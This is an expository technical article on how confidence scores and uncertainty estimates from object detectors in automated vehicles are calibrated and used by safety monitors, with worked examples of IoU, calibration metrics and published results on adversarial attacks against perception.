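# Confidence scores and uncertainty estimates in the safety monitoring of perception systems

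## Object detectors, adversarial attacks and safety monitors

A perception system turns the output of cameras, laser scanners (lidar) and radar into a description of the surroundings that a machine can act on. In an automated car, that description is mostly a list of items such as a vehicle ahead, a pedestrian on the right and two lane lines. Neural networks produce most of the list and attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each item. People often take a high score to mean that they can trust the item. An uncertainty estimate, by contrast, is how far an output may be from the truth, in the output's own units. For example, the car ahead may be 30 m away, give or take 2 m. Safety monitors, which check a perception system while it runs and trigger a safer action when it fails, use both numbers. Using a confidence score as if it were an uncertainty estimate causes problems.

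### From a camera frame to the brakes

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on automated vehicles, divides driving software into perception, planning and control, where each stage relies on the output of the one before it.

The frame goes first to an object detector, a network that proposes many possible objects. Each proposal consists of a bounding box (a rectangle around the supposed object), a class such as "car" or "stop sign", and a confidence score, which the network learned to produce from labelled examples. A lane-detection network works in much the same way but proposes lines instead of boxes.

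Most proposals are background, so the software deletes every one whose score falls below a threshold. The default threshold is 0.35 in TIER IV's *autoware tensorrt yolox*, a camera detector for the open-source driving software Autoware. The documentation calls the score an "existence probability score", which suggests that it is about whether an object is there.

Several of the surviving boxes usually surround the same object. The standard remedy is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any others that overlap it too much. *YOLO26* (2025) notes that the overlap threshold has to be tuned by hand (Autoware's default is 0.7). Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, report that most detectors built on convolutional networks still need this step, though their newer design outputs a single box per object directly. In detectors that use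 the step, the score determines which position the rest of the car works with, but the highest-scoring box is not necessarily the best placed.

The tracker then links boxes from one frame to the next. Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker* gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity using a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining an object's predicted position with a new measurement of it. Trackers are designed to delay changes to their output. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses settings from Baidu's Apollo driving software, under which the tracker adds an object after four consecutive frames with a detection and drops it after six consecutive frames without one. A tracker from the research literature waits 40 frames before it drops an object.

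Autoware's tracker also has separate switches for whether to trust a detector's existence probability, object sizes, classes and orientations. An engineer can therefore accept a detector's evidence that an object is present while ignoring its estimate of the object's size.

The planner receives the resulting list and chooses a path and a speed, which the controller turns into steering and braking. The planner does not have the image, so it plans for a car 44 m ahead if the list puts one there.

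### Matches, misses and false detections

An item on the list can be wrong in several ways. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: existence uncertainty is about whether the object is there, classification uncertainty about whether it is, say, a pedestrian or a cyclist, and state uncertainty about its position, speed and size. Detectors are usually graded by intersection over union (IoU), which mixes existence with position. IoU is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover.

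If the true box around a car is 100 pixels square, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes overlap by 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Their combined area is 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. A common rule counts anything above 0.5 as a match, so this box passes. If the box were 40 pixels too far to the right instead, the IoU would be 6,000 / 14,000, or 0.43, and the grading would record two errors. The car would count as a miss because no box matches it, and the box would count as a false detection, as a box around empty road would.

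The rule allows fairly large errors in metres. If the car is 1.8 m wide, each pixel covers 1.8 cm, and a box can sit about 33 pixels, or 0.6 m, to one side and still pass. Errors in distance can be larger. If a box lies wholly inside the true one but is 10% too small in both width and height, the IoU is 0.81, well above the threshold for a match. Yet a system that judges distance from apparent size would place a car at 40 m at 44 m.

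Grading of this kind also affects the choice of score threshold. A low threshold lets in false detections, while a high one discards real objects. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025), a comparison of image-segmentation models, tries a grid of thresholds on validation images and judges them by the F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error into one figure. Position affects that choice only through whether a detection passes or fails the IoU test. The resulting threshold may be sensible for deciding whether an object is present, but it isn't tuned to keep position errors small.

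### Hiding, inventing and displacing

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input or the scene that is meant to cause a perception error. The three main kinds, as Khan and colleagues list them, are hiding attacks, which conceal a real object; appearing attacks, which create one that does not exist; and "move-in, move-out" attacks, which displace a real object by shifting the tracker's box away from its correct position. *SwitchPatch* (2025) adds "far" and "near" displacement attacks, which make an obstacle seem farther away or closer than it is.

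Many authors treat misclassification as a separate aim. *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a more robust detector, counts an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, misclassifies it or places its box poorly. For a planner, though, a mislabelled stop sign amounts to a hidden stop sign plus an invented sign of another kind, so the three aims cover misclassification well enough.

Attacks on object detectors differ in how they affect the confidence score. To hide an object from the planner, an attacker must remove its box or push its score below the threshold. To invent an object, the attacker must make the detector give a high enough score to a box with no object in it. An attack that shifts an object's apparent position need not change its score.

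An attack's strength is how much the attacker may change, such as a limit on pixel changes or patch area, while its effect is the resulting error in the perception output or the vehicle's motion. Wang and colleagues measured how much the two can differ. They took published attacks meant to hide stop signs, filmed the altered signs from a real road, and fed the resulting detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The most effective attack suppressed 71.2% of detections, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

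Braking distance explains most of this. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop, and under one of the attacks the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 m, so the tracker kept tracking the sign and the car stopped. Wang and colleagues then designed attacks that took the rest of the vehicle into account. These attacks still altered only the sign, and they caused violations in roughly 70% of runs on average. Braking strength also affected the results. At 35 mph, with the same sign and tracker settings, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs when the car braked at 3.4 m/s² and in none when it braked at 6.0 m/s².

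Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) found the same gap when a detector reports objects that are not there. *Dynamic Deception* tested in a driving simulator whether patterned clothing on pedestrians could pass for a stop sign. With one pedestrian, the detector's output shifted towards "stop sign", but the car did not stop in any of ten runs, since an error has to last to get past the tracker. When two pedestrians walked along with the car, it came to a full stop in up to half of the runs.

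Researchers can measure the effect of displacement attacks in metres. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), the attack shifted the perceived position of another vehicle by up to 0.70 m, less than half the width of a car, and the driving software braked hard in up to 66.7% of cases. Sato and colleagues' lane-centering attack similarly shifts the perceived position of the lane. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), it could take a car out of its lane within a driver's reaction time.

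The later stages can also absorb a displacement. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), which studies vehicles that share their perception data, describes a very small shift that the tracker absorbed almost entirely, and a phantom car that had no effect because it stayed far enough ahead. In other runs, a phantom made the victim brake to 18 km/h, and hidden vehicles led to low-speed collisions. So even someone who knows that an attack is under way and how strong it is can predict rather little about what it will do to the car.

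### What a safety monitor has to settle

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) defines safety monitors as components that check whether the system is violating specific safety properties and trigger corrective actions. The survey treats monitors as necessary for perception networks partly because these networks can be wrong with high confidence. Anyone building a monitor has to settle three questions: is anything wrong, how large could the error be, and what should be done?

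In older systems, one rule could deal with all three. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone, where the monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Both quantities are in metres, and the monitor can act directly on the comparison. When a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, the distance itself is uncertain.

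Much of the research has concentrated on detecting whether something is wrong. The monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), for example, requires a majority of independent perception paths to confirm each object in a zone around the vehicle, and it raises a safety flag when the paths' outputs differ by more than a tolerance that engineers derive from a hazard analysis. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies stop at a basic flag like this and do not investigate what should happen next. The usual fallbacks are to hand control to a human driver, which is hazardous when there is little time, or to brake hard, which may be unsafe on a motorway.

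The survey points out that a network predicting a steering angle is always off by some amount, so even flagging a failure requires someone to set a limit on the error first.

A braking example shows what an alarm leaves out. A car travels at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) towards a stationary obstacle that its perception system places 30 m ahead. Ignoring reaction time, the distance needed to stop is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

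where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. Wang and colleagues' two braking levels give 36 m at 3.4 m/s² and about 20 m at 6.0 m/s², the most their car could do. To stop within 30 m, the car must brake at 4.1 m/s², which is firm but unremarkable.

Suppose an alarm now signals an error in the perception output. If the distance could be off by 2 m, the obstacle is at least 28 m away, so braking at 4.4 m/s² is enough and the planner barely has to change anything. If it could be off by 12 m, the obstacle may be only 18 m away, and then full braking from this instant still ends in a collision at about 12 mph, so the car may have to steer as well. Or the obstacle may be 42 m away, in which case gentle braking is enough and an emergency stop mainly endangers whoever is driving behind. The alarm is the same in all of these cases, so a planner that has only the alarm must either assume the worst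 every time, and brake hard for many harmless errors, or use a fixed response that may not fit.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) illustrates what a monitor can do when it has more information than a warning flag. With perfect perception, a simulated vehicle completed all 54 test scenarios safely; with a learned perception module, it collided or left its lane in 45 of them. The proposed monitor corrects each perception output using a set, built from data, of the true states that could have produced it. This kept the vehicle safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios. In the other 12, the true state had at some point fallen outside the set. An uncertainty estimate of this kind is useful only if it contains the true state, so someone has to check that it does.

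Confidence scores are convenient inputs for a monitor because the detector already produces one for every object in every frame. A sudden drop may well indicate a problem, such as an attack. But the score has no units, so an engineer can't convert a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 into a position error in metres unless someone has measured how scores relate to position errors and shown that the relation holds when an attacker tries to break it. The engineer therefore needs to determine which of the monitor's three questions a confidence score can settle and which need an uncertainty estimate.

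## What a confidence score measures and how it is calibrated

A confidence score is an estimate of the chance that some event is true, and detectors differ in which event that is. Developers fix the event when they choose the training labels. For most detectors the label is a plain yes or no, such as whether a proposed box contains a car, and training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss

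$$L = -\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where *p* is the score and *y* is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose 90% of the proposals with a certain appearance really are cars. Averaged over those proposals, the loss is smallest at *p* = 0.9, so in principle cross-entropy pulls the score towards a true frequency. But the formula contains nothing about pixels or metres. A separate loss trains the box's coordinates, and *y* is the same for a box that fits the car tightly as for one that only just qualifies.

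### How the main detector families produce scores

Faster R-CNN, a widely used older detector, proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one. The classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for every class and one more for "background". The softmax function turns the logits *z* into scores that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A pedestrian score of 0.9 leaves 0.1 for the background and all other classes together. During training, a region counts as a pedestrian if it overlaps a labelled pedestrian enough, and the score estimates the chance that it does. The network also outputs a correction to the region's edges, but the overlap is measured before this correction, so the score refers to the region as first proposed and not to the final box.

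Several detectors in the YOLO family, including the YOLOX model that Autoware uses, compute confidence by multiplying a class score by an "objectness" score. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) describes objectness as a foreground-or-background score for each small patch of the image, also trained with cross-entropy. An objectness of 0.95 and a class score of 0.8 give a confidence of 0.76. Swapping the two values gives the same confidence, but the doubt is then mainly about whether an object is there at all.

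Detectors descended from DETR, a transformer-based design, start from a fixed number of "queries", each yielding one box. Many of them, such as Deformable DETR, pass each class's logit through a sigmoid, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), so the scores for different classes need not add up to 1. In training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one query. The paired query gets the label 1 for the object's class, and unpaired queries get 0 for every class, even if one of them has placed an equally good box on the same object. A good box can therefore get a low score because another query has detected the same object.

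Lane-detection networks often output a fixed set of lines, each with a probability that the line exists. Training uses a cross-entropy loss to fit this probability to a label for whether the line is there. A separate output gives the line's sideways position and has its own loss. If the line exists, a probability of 0.98 is therefore a good estimate even when the network draws the line half a metre too far to the left.

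Some detectors build the accuracy of the box's position into the score. *RiO-DETRv2* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), a detector for rotated objects such as ships in aerial images, replaces the label 1 with a quality value between 0 and 1 that falls as the box's centre, size or angle gets worse. Other detectors predict the IoU of their own boxes and multiply the class score by it. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania) reports that this practice is common among recent designs. A score of 0.8 can therefore mean different things in two detectors, even if both output it in the same format.

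*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that post-processing a detector's proposals substantially changes how well the scores agree with observed frequencies. Checking the calibration of the raw network output therefore doesn't show whether the scores on the boxes that reach the tracker are calibrated.

### Measuring calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of correct reports, so that reports scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Training with cross-entropy loss should produce calibrated scores but often doesn't. Riedlinger and colleagues note that training with yes-or-no labels mainly helps networks get the class right, and that networks tend to produce extreme probabilities and become overconfident.

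The standard measure for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts *n* predictions into *J* bins by score, for example 0.80 to 0.84, and compares the mean score in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\big|\,\bar p_j - \text{accuracy}_j\,\big|$$

Here *n_j* is the number of predictions in bin *j* and *p̄_j* is their mean score. A perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE of 0.

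The version for detectors, D-ECE, replaces accuracy with precision, the share of reported boxes that match a real object of the right class, usually with an IoU of at least 0.5. Oksuz and colleagues objected that two detectors with the same precision can place their boxes very differently. Their location-aware version, LaECE, compares the mean score with precision multiplied by the mean IoU of the matched boxes. They compute it separately for each class and average the results so that common classes don't dominate.

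Suppose a bin contains 100 boxes with a mean score of 0.9, and 90 of them match a real object, with a mean IoU of 0.7. The D-ECE gap is |0.9 − 0.90| = 0. The LaECE gap is |0.9 − 0.90 × 0.7| = |0.9 − 0.63| = 0.27. The scores are perfectly calibrated to how often boxes match an object, but much too high when the measure also includes how well the boxes are placed.

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, give an example with two detected cars, whose boxes have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. The scores that minimise D-ECE are 1 for the first car and 0 for the second, because only the first box passes the IoU threshold of 0.5. The score of 1 doesn't show how well the first box fits, and the score of 0 wrongly suggests that the second car isn't there. The scores that minimise LaECE are 0.74 and 0. Kuzucu and colleagues propose removing the match threshold, in a variant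 called LaECE₀, so that the target score for each box is its IoU, here 0.74 and 0.48.

All of these measures compare averages, and a bin's average score can be right while most of the individual scores in it are wrong. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore also report the mean absolute difference between each box's score and its own IoU. For Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors they tested, recalibration reduced LaECE₀ to 6.7 percentage points, but an individual score still differed from its box's IoU by 19.3 points on average. The larger figure is the relevant one for judging a single detection, such as the car ahead.

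Averages can also hide errors that depend on a box's position or size. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) recommends binning by the box's horizontal and vertical position, width and height as well as by score. Five bins in each of these five dimensions make 3,125 cells, so the method needs a lot of data, and many cells will contain few boxes or none.

The result also depends on which boxes the evaluator includes. Oksuz and colleagues padded a detector's output with one-pixel dummy boxes, all scored 0. Because none of them matched an object, their scores were perfectly calibrated, and LaECE improved although the detector had not changed. Real detectors also output many more boxes than there are objects. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the detector ATSS output an average of 86.4 boxes per image, compared with an average of 7.3 objects. Evaluators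 usually discard low-scoring boxes first, but Kuzucu and colleagues found that the choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. The worst of five detectors by D-ECE at a threshold of 0.3 was the best at 0.7. A calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with the threshold that the vehicle will use.

### From a calibrated score to metres

A camera can estimate the distance to a pedestrian from the height of the box:

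$$\text{range} = \frac{f \times H}{h}$$

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *H* the person's real height and *h* the height of the box in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall and a true box 50 pixels high, the range is 34 m.

Suppose the detector reports a box that has the right width and lies inside the true one but is only 25 pixels high. The IoU is 0.5, so the box still counts as a match at that threshold, but the estimated range is 68 m. A box of the right width that is 100 pixels high and encloses the true one also has an IoU of 0.5 but gives 17 m.

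Shifting a box sideways by a third of its width, the limit for the car in the earlier example, also gives an IoU of 0.5 but doesn't change the estimated distance. For a person 0.6 m wide, an IoU of 0.5 can therefore correspond to an error of 0.2 m to one side or 34 m in distance. The 90 matches in the bin of 100 boxes above could include errors of both kinds, and the D-ECE gap would still be 0.

A location-aware score is less ambiguous, but it still combines the rate of false detections and the accuracy of the boxes in one number. In that bin, with 90 matches in 100 detections and a mean IoU of 0.7, a score calibrated for LaECE would be the product of the two, 0.63. A bin with 70 matches in 100 and a mean IoU of 0.9 would have the same calibrated score. In the pedestrian example, a nested box with an IoU of 0.7 gives a range of 49 m, and one with an IoU of 0.9 gives 38 m. A score of 0.63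 might therefore mean few false detections with poor distance estimates or many false detections with good distance estimates, and a planner should treat these two cases quite differently.

The same pixel error also lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026), a study of detecting people in infrared drone images, calculates that an error of two pixels across and one pixel down gives an IoU of 0.87 for a box of 32 × 96 pixels but 0.30 for a box of 4 × 12 pixels. In the study's data, boxes that failed the 0.5 test and had no other person nearby were typically off by 4.5 pixels, while a person typically measured 22 pixels diagonally. A distant pedestrian can therefore count as a miss because of a pixel error that would hardly matter for a near one.

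Placement can be defined in metres instead. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) evaluates detectors that output three-dimensional boxes, and matches boxes to objects by the distance between their centres. In its version of LaECE, the quality of a match falls linearly from 1 at zero distance to 0 at 2 m, so a box that is 0.6 m off has a quality of 0.7. The target for the score still combines the quality of the matches with the number of false detections, so the distance cannot be recovered from the target alone. Detectors that report a position error in metres do so through a separate output, such as a standard deviation.

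### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Engineers can correct a detector's scores after training without touching the rest of the network. This is called post-hoc calibration, and it needs a set of labelled images that the network did not train on. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number *T*:

$$p' = \sigma(z/T)$$

A score of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of 2.2. Dividing the logit by *T* = 2 gives 1.1, which lowers the score to 0.75. Values of *T* above 1 move scores towards 0.5, which helps with an overconfident network, and values below 1 move them towards 0 or 1. The engineer picks the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out images.

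For a sigmoid score, temperature scaling has an obvious weakness. A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and 0 divided by any *T* is still 0. If only 30% of the boxes scored 0.5 match a real object, no temperature can correct that. Platt scaling, the older of the two methods, adds a shift:

$$p' = \sigma(az + b)$$

Setting *b* to −0.85 moves a score of 0.5 to 0.3. Temperature scaling is the special case where *a* = 1/*T* and *b* = 0, although *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) presents it as an extension of Platt scaling from binary to multiclass problems, where it divides all of the softmax logits by the same *T*. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) constructs a case where Platt scaling leaves scores miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because no choice of *a* and *b* produces the curve that would correct them. Isotonic regression avoids this limit by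 fitting a step function that can take any shape as long as it never decreases, but it needs more data.

None of the three methods changes the predicted bounding boxes. They also preserve the order of the scores within the group they apply to, except that isotonic regression can create ties, so accuracy hardly changes. When the detector places the pedestrian at 68 m instead of the true 34 m, calibration changes the confidence score but does not correct the distance.

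The alternative is to train the network to be calibrated from the start, generally by adding a term to its loss. For several years papers on detectors reported that this worked better than post-hoc correction. Kuzucu and colleagues tested the claim with Deformable DETR on COCO and found the opposite. Cal-DETR was the best of the training-time methods by D-ECE. All figures are in percentage points, for boxes with a score above 0.30:

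| Method | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Cal-DETR (training-time) | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to matches | 0.9 | 16.3 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to matches | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to matches and IoU | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to matches and IoU | 10.2 | 8.9 |

Platt scaling nearly eliminated the D-ECE but made LaECE worse than no calibration. Fitting to IoU lowered LaECE but left most of the D-ECE. The two measures conflict because D-ECE compares the score with the chance of a match, while LaECE compares it with that chance multiplied by the box's expected overlap. One score can't equal both unless every matched box is perfect. Whoever calibrates a detector therefore has to choose which of the two the score should express, and anyone who reads the score has to know which one was chosen.

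Kuzucu and colleagues also explain how the earlier comparisons went wrong. Those studies had fitted the post-hoc correction on images from a different collection. When Kuzucu and colleagues did the same, isotonic regression worsened the detector's D-ECE from 12.8 to 14.2, whereas fitting it on COCO images reduced the D-ECE to 1.3. Some of the baselines were also undertrained. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from German cities, training the uncalibrated detector for longer and on larger images reduced its D-ECE from 13.8 to 2.9. Cal-DETR reached 4.0 under the same conditions.

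Later work mostly supports the finding for images that resemble the calibration data. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried both approaches with a camera-based 3D detector on nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. The uncalibrated D-ECE was 8.6. Cal-DETR raised it to 9.3, and isotonic regression fitted separately for each class lowered it to 3.0. They note that Cal-DETR was designed for two-dimensional detection, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to it. Isotonic regression lowered LaECE, with placement measured in metres, only from 27.2 to 22.9. The corrected scores were therefore a good guide to whether a box matched an object but still a poor guide to how accurately it was placed.

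Zhang and Su found a case where calibrating during training helps. On their images of tiny infrared figures, a calibration loss that used IoU to decide which boxes were correct increased LaECE in all three groups of images, for example from 0.069 to 0.076 in the group with the weakest contrast. The loss trained the network to lower its scores for boxes that were only a few pixels off. Calibration error was lower when the loss instead used a measure of correctness that treats a given pixel error the same at every box size, and isotonic regression afterwards reduced it further. They measured this improvement with the same definition of correctness they had used in training, which favours their method, but a separate check using the distance between box centres gave the same result. Correction after training can rescale the scores, but it can't reverse the effects of training with a badly chosen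 label.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*. Giving an infrared detector the true temperature differences between people and their surroundings raised its ECE from about 0.05 to 0.14. Temperature scaling removed most of the increase that came from the absolute temperature scale, but the part that came from pairing each person with the correct background remained. The two approaches are also starting to overlap. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) fits a post-hoc correction for classifiers during training.

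A change of conditions is the greater practical problem, because a correction fitted in clear weather applies the same curve in snow. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), on detectors that move between environments, warns that scores can become too high or too low, by amounts that vary with class and object size, and that this is hard to fix without labelled images from the new environment. When Beemelmanns and colleagues added simulated bad weather and sensor faults, the D-ECE of the class-wise isotonic correction rose from 3.0 to 7.4. That was still better than the uncorrected detector's 13.0 in the same conditions, but close to the uncorrected detector's result on clean data.

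Their own method also adjusts the correction according to how closely a detection's internal features resemble those of correct detections from training. Under the simulated faults, this only reduced the error from 7.4 to 7.2. It helped more when they calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, where D-ECE fell from 5.1 to 3.6.

In bad conditions, good calibration can also give a false impression of good perception. Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression to reduce LaECE₀ on foggy Cityscapes scenes from 18.5 to 10.0, almost as low as in clear weather. But the detector's overall error, which counts misses, false detections and poor placement, was much higher in fog (69.5) than in clear weather (56.8).

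### Objects without a score

ECE, D-ECE and LaECE are averages over the boxes that a detector reports. Suppose a set of images contains 100 pedestrians, and the detector reports 60 boxes, each with a score of 0.95, of which 57 are correct. The D-ECE is 0, even though the detector missed 43 pedestrians. Some of them may have had a box whose score fell below the threshold, and others may never have had a box near them, but in both cases the planner receives no score for them.

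Detectors often miss objects, which then have no score. Co-DETR, after calibration and with a well-chosen threshold, found 77.3% of the objects in the COCO images Kuzucu and colleagues used for testing, so over a fifth had no score. Misses matter even more when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites experiments by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector trained on one driving dataset and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects. It adds that a threshold tuned once on familiar images does not guarantee any particular miss rate on unfamiliar ones.

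A planner needs to know the probability that a stretch of road is empty when the detector has drawn no boxes there. Riedlinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary detectors can supply this probability. The obvious method is to multiply together the chances that each patch or pixel in the region is free of objects, which treats the uncertainty at each pixel as independent of its neighbours. The result falls quickly as the region grows. If each pixel has a 0.999 chance of being free, a region of 1,000 pixels has a 0.37 chance, and a region of 2,000 pixels has only a 0.14 chance. Over a full Cityscapes image of about 2.1 million pixels, a 0.001 chance of an object at each pixel would add up to about 2,100 expected objects.

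Riedlinger and colleagues placed 50 random boxes in each Cityscapes image and compared the predicted chance that a box was empty with how often boxes were actually empty. For boxes with an area of 1,000 pixels, two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, both had a calibration error of 0.9915, close to the worst possible value. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.5435 and Platt scaling to 0.0023. But when they fitted the correction at one box size and applied it at others, the error returned to about the level of the uncorrected detectors. A planner has to check regions of many sizes, so a correction that works for only one size is of little use.

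Even the calibration error of 0.0023 is less impressive than it looks. An error of 0.9915 is only possible here if more than 99% of the boxes were empty and the detectors put the chance of emptiness near 0. A formula that gave every box a 99% chance of being empty, whatever the image contained, would also have had a calibration error close to 0, but it would not have helped find the occupied boxes.

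Riedlinger and colleagues propose a network that predicts the density of object centres across the image. If λ is that density, the probability that a region *A* contains no centre is

$$P(A \text{ is empty}) = \exp\left(-\int_A \lambda\right)$$

Training fits the density to the number and position of the labelled objects, so a low density spread over the entire image incurs a large loss if it adds up to thousands of objects. For regions of 1,000 pixels, the calibration error was between 0.0018 and 0.0029 for three versions of the network, without any correction for box size, and it stayed below 0.02 for regions ten times larger. These figures are for regions without an object's centre, but a lorry can block a lane while its centre is outside it. For regions that no part of any object's box touches, the error at 1,000 pixels was between 0.07 and 0.11. The networks were also somewhat less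 accurate detectors, with an average precision of 49% to 55%, compared with 59% for Faster R-CNN and 57% for CenterNet.

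## How uncertainty about position is estimated and checked

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score does not measure how far a reported position may be from the true one. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a standard deviation in metres, written σ, which is the square root of the average squared deviation from the mean. If a detector's errors average to zero, σ is roughly the size of a typical error.

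Most methods also assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here μ is the predicted position and *y* the true one. About 68% of true positions lie within one standard deviation (σ) of the prediction, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. If a detector places a car at 30 m with σ = 0.5 m, the car should be between 29 and 31 m away in 95% of such cases. This holds only if the errors follow a normal distribution and 0.5 m is the correct standard deviation. Expressing σ in metres does not ensure either condition, and a network can output σ = 0.5 m for a car that it has placed 5 m too far away.

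### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Some position errors come from the image itself. A distant car covers only a few pixels, a lorry may hide half of it, and human labellers disagree about where its edges are. This is data (or aleatoric) uncertainty, and more training images don't remove it. Other errors arise because the network hasn't learned something, such as what a tram looks like or how fog changes a scene. This is model (or epistemic) uncertainty, and suitable training data reduces it.

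If the two are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. With 0.20 m of data uncertainty and 0.15 m of model uncertainty, the total is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.15^2} = \sqrt{0.0625} = 0.25\text{ m}$$

Adding the standard deviations directly would give 0.35 m, which is too high because the two errors often partly cancel. In this example, even unlimited training data would only reduce the total from 0.25 m to 0.20 m.

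### Networks that predict a variance

The cheapest method adds an output to the detector, so that it predicts a variance σ² alongside each coordinate μ. Training then minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the normal distribution without its constant:

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2$$

The first term divides the squared error by the predicted variance, so a large error adds a lot to the loss if the predicted variance is small. Predicting an enormous variance for every object would make this term small, but the second term prevents that because it grows with the variance. Suppose a car is 1 m from its predicted position. The loss is 6.6 for σ = 0.25 m and 1.4 for σ = 4 m, and it reaches its minimum of 0.5 at σ = 1 m. The images need to be labelled only with the true positions, not with uncertainties.

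The loss is smallest when σ² equals the mean squared error over many cases that look alike to the network. This loss should therefore produce correct variances, much as cross-entropy should produce calibrated scores, but it falls short in a similar way. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* that errors are typically smaller on training images than in real use, so the predicted variances are too small. The simplest correction, a form of temperature scaling, multiplies every σ by one constant fitted on held-out images.

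The loss can also make the predicted positions worse. Because it divides the squared error by σ², objects with a large predicted variance have little influence on training, and the network may stop improving on the hardest cases. Klushyn and colleagues, several of whom work at Airbus, avoid this by freezing a trained detector that marks points, such as a person's joints or the corners of a runway. They train only additional outputs, which describe an ellipse in pixels around each point. The detector's positions don't change, which is useful if it has already passed a safety validation.

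A variance learned in this way covers data uncertainty and the network's usual errors on familiar images. But the same network predicts both the position and the variance, and there is no particular reason for the variance to be right on an image unlike any in the training set.

### Dropout, ensembles and evidential outputs

Model uncertainty can be estimated from the disagreement between networks that fit the training data about equally well. A developer trains an ensemble of several networks from different random starting points, runs them all on the same image and takes the standard deviation of their outputs. Suppose six networks place a car at 29.8, 29.9, 29.9, 30.1, 30.1 and 30.2 m. The mean is 30.0 m and the standard deviation is about 0.15 m. If each network also predicts a variance, the average of those variances estimates the data uncertainty and is added to the variance between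 the networks' outputs, as before.

An ensemble of six models needs six times the computation of one. Its members also share their training data, so they may all make the same mistake, and then their agreement is misleading.

Monte Carlo dropout produces several outputs from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the result doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Normally every unit stays on after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout the random switching continues, and the software runs the same image through the network several times. The outputs differ slightly, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. This avoids training several networks, but every frame still needs several runs.

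Each run of a detector produces its own list of boxes, so the software has to work out which boxes from different runs belong to the same object before it can calculate their spread.

Evidential methods need only one run. Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026), in *Ev-YOLO*, apply the idea to YOLOv8, a detector that locates each edge of a box by spreading probability over 16 bins, each standing for a possible distance from a reference point. Their version outputs an amount of evidence *e_k* for every bin instead, which can be zero but not negative. The uncertainty *u* of the edge depends on the total:

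$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1), \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

where *K* = 16 is the number of bins. With no evidence at all, *S* is 16 and *u* is 1. With 144 units of evidence, *S* is 160 and *u* is 0.1. A term in the training loss penalises evidence for the wrong bins, which should keep the total low when the network has little to go on.

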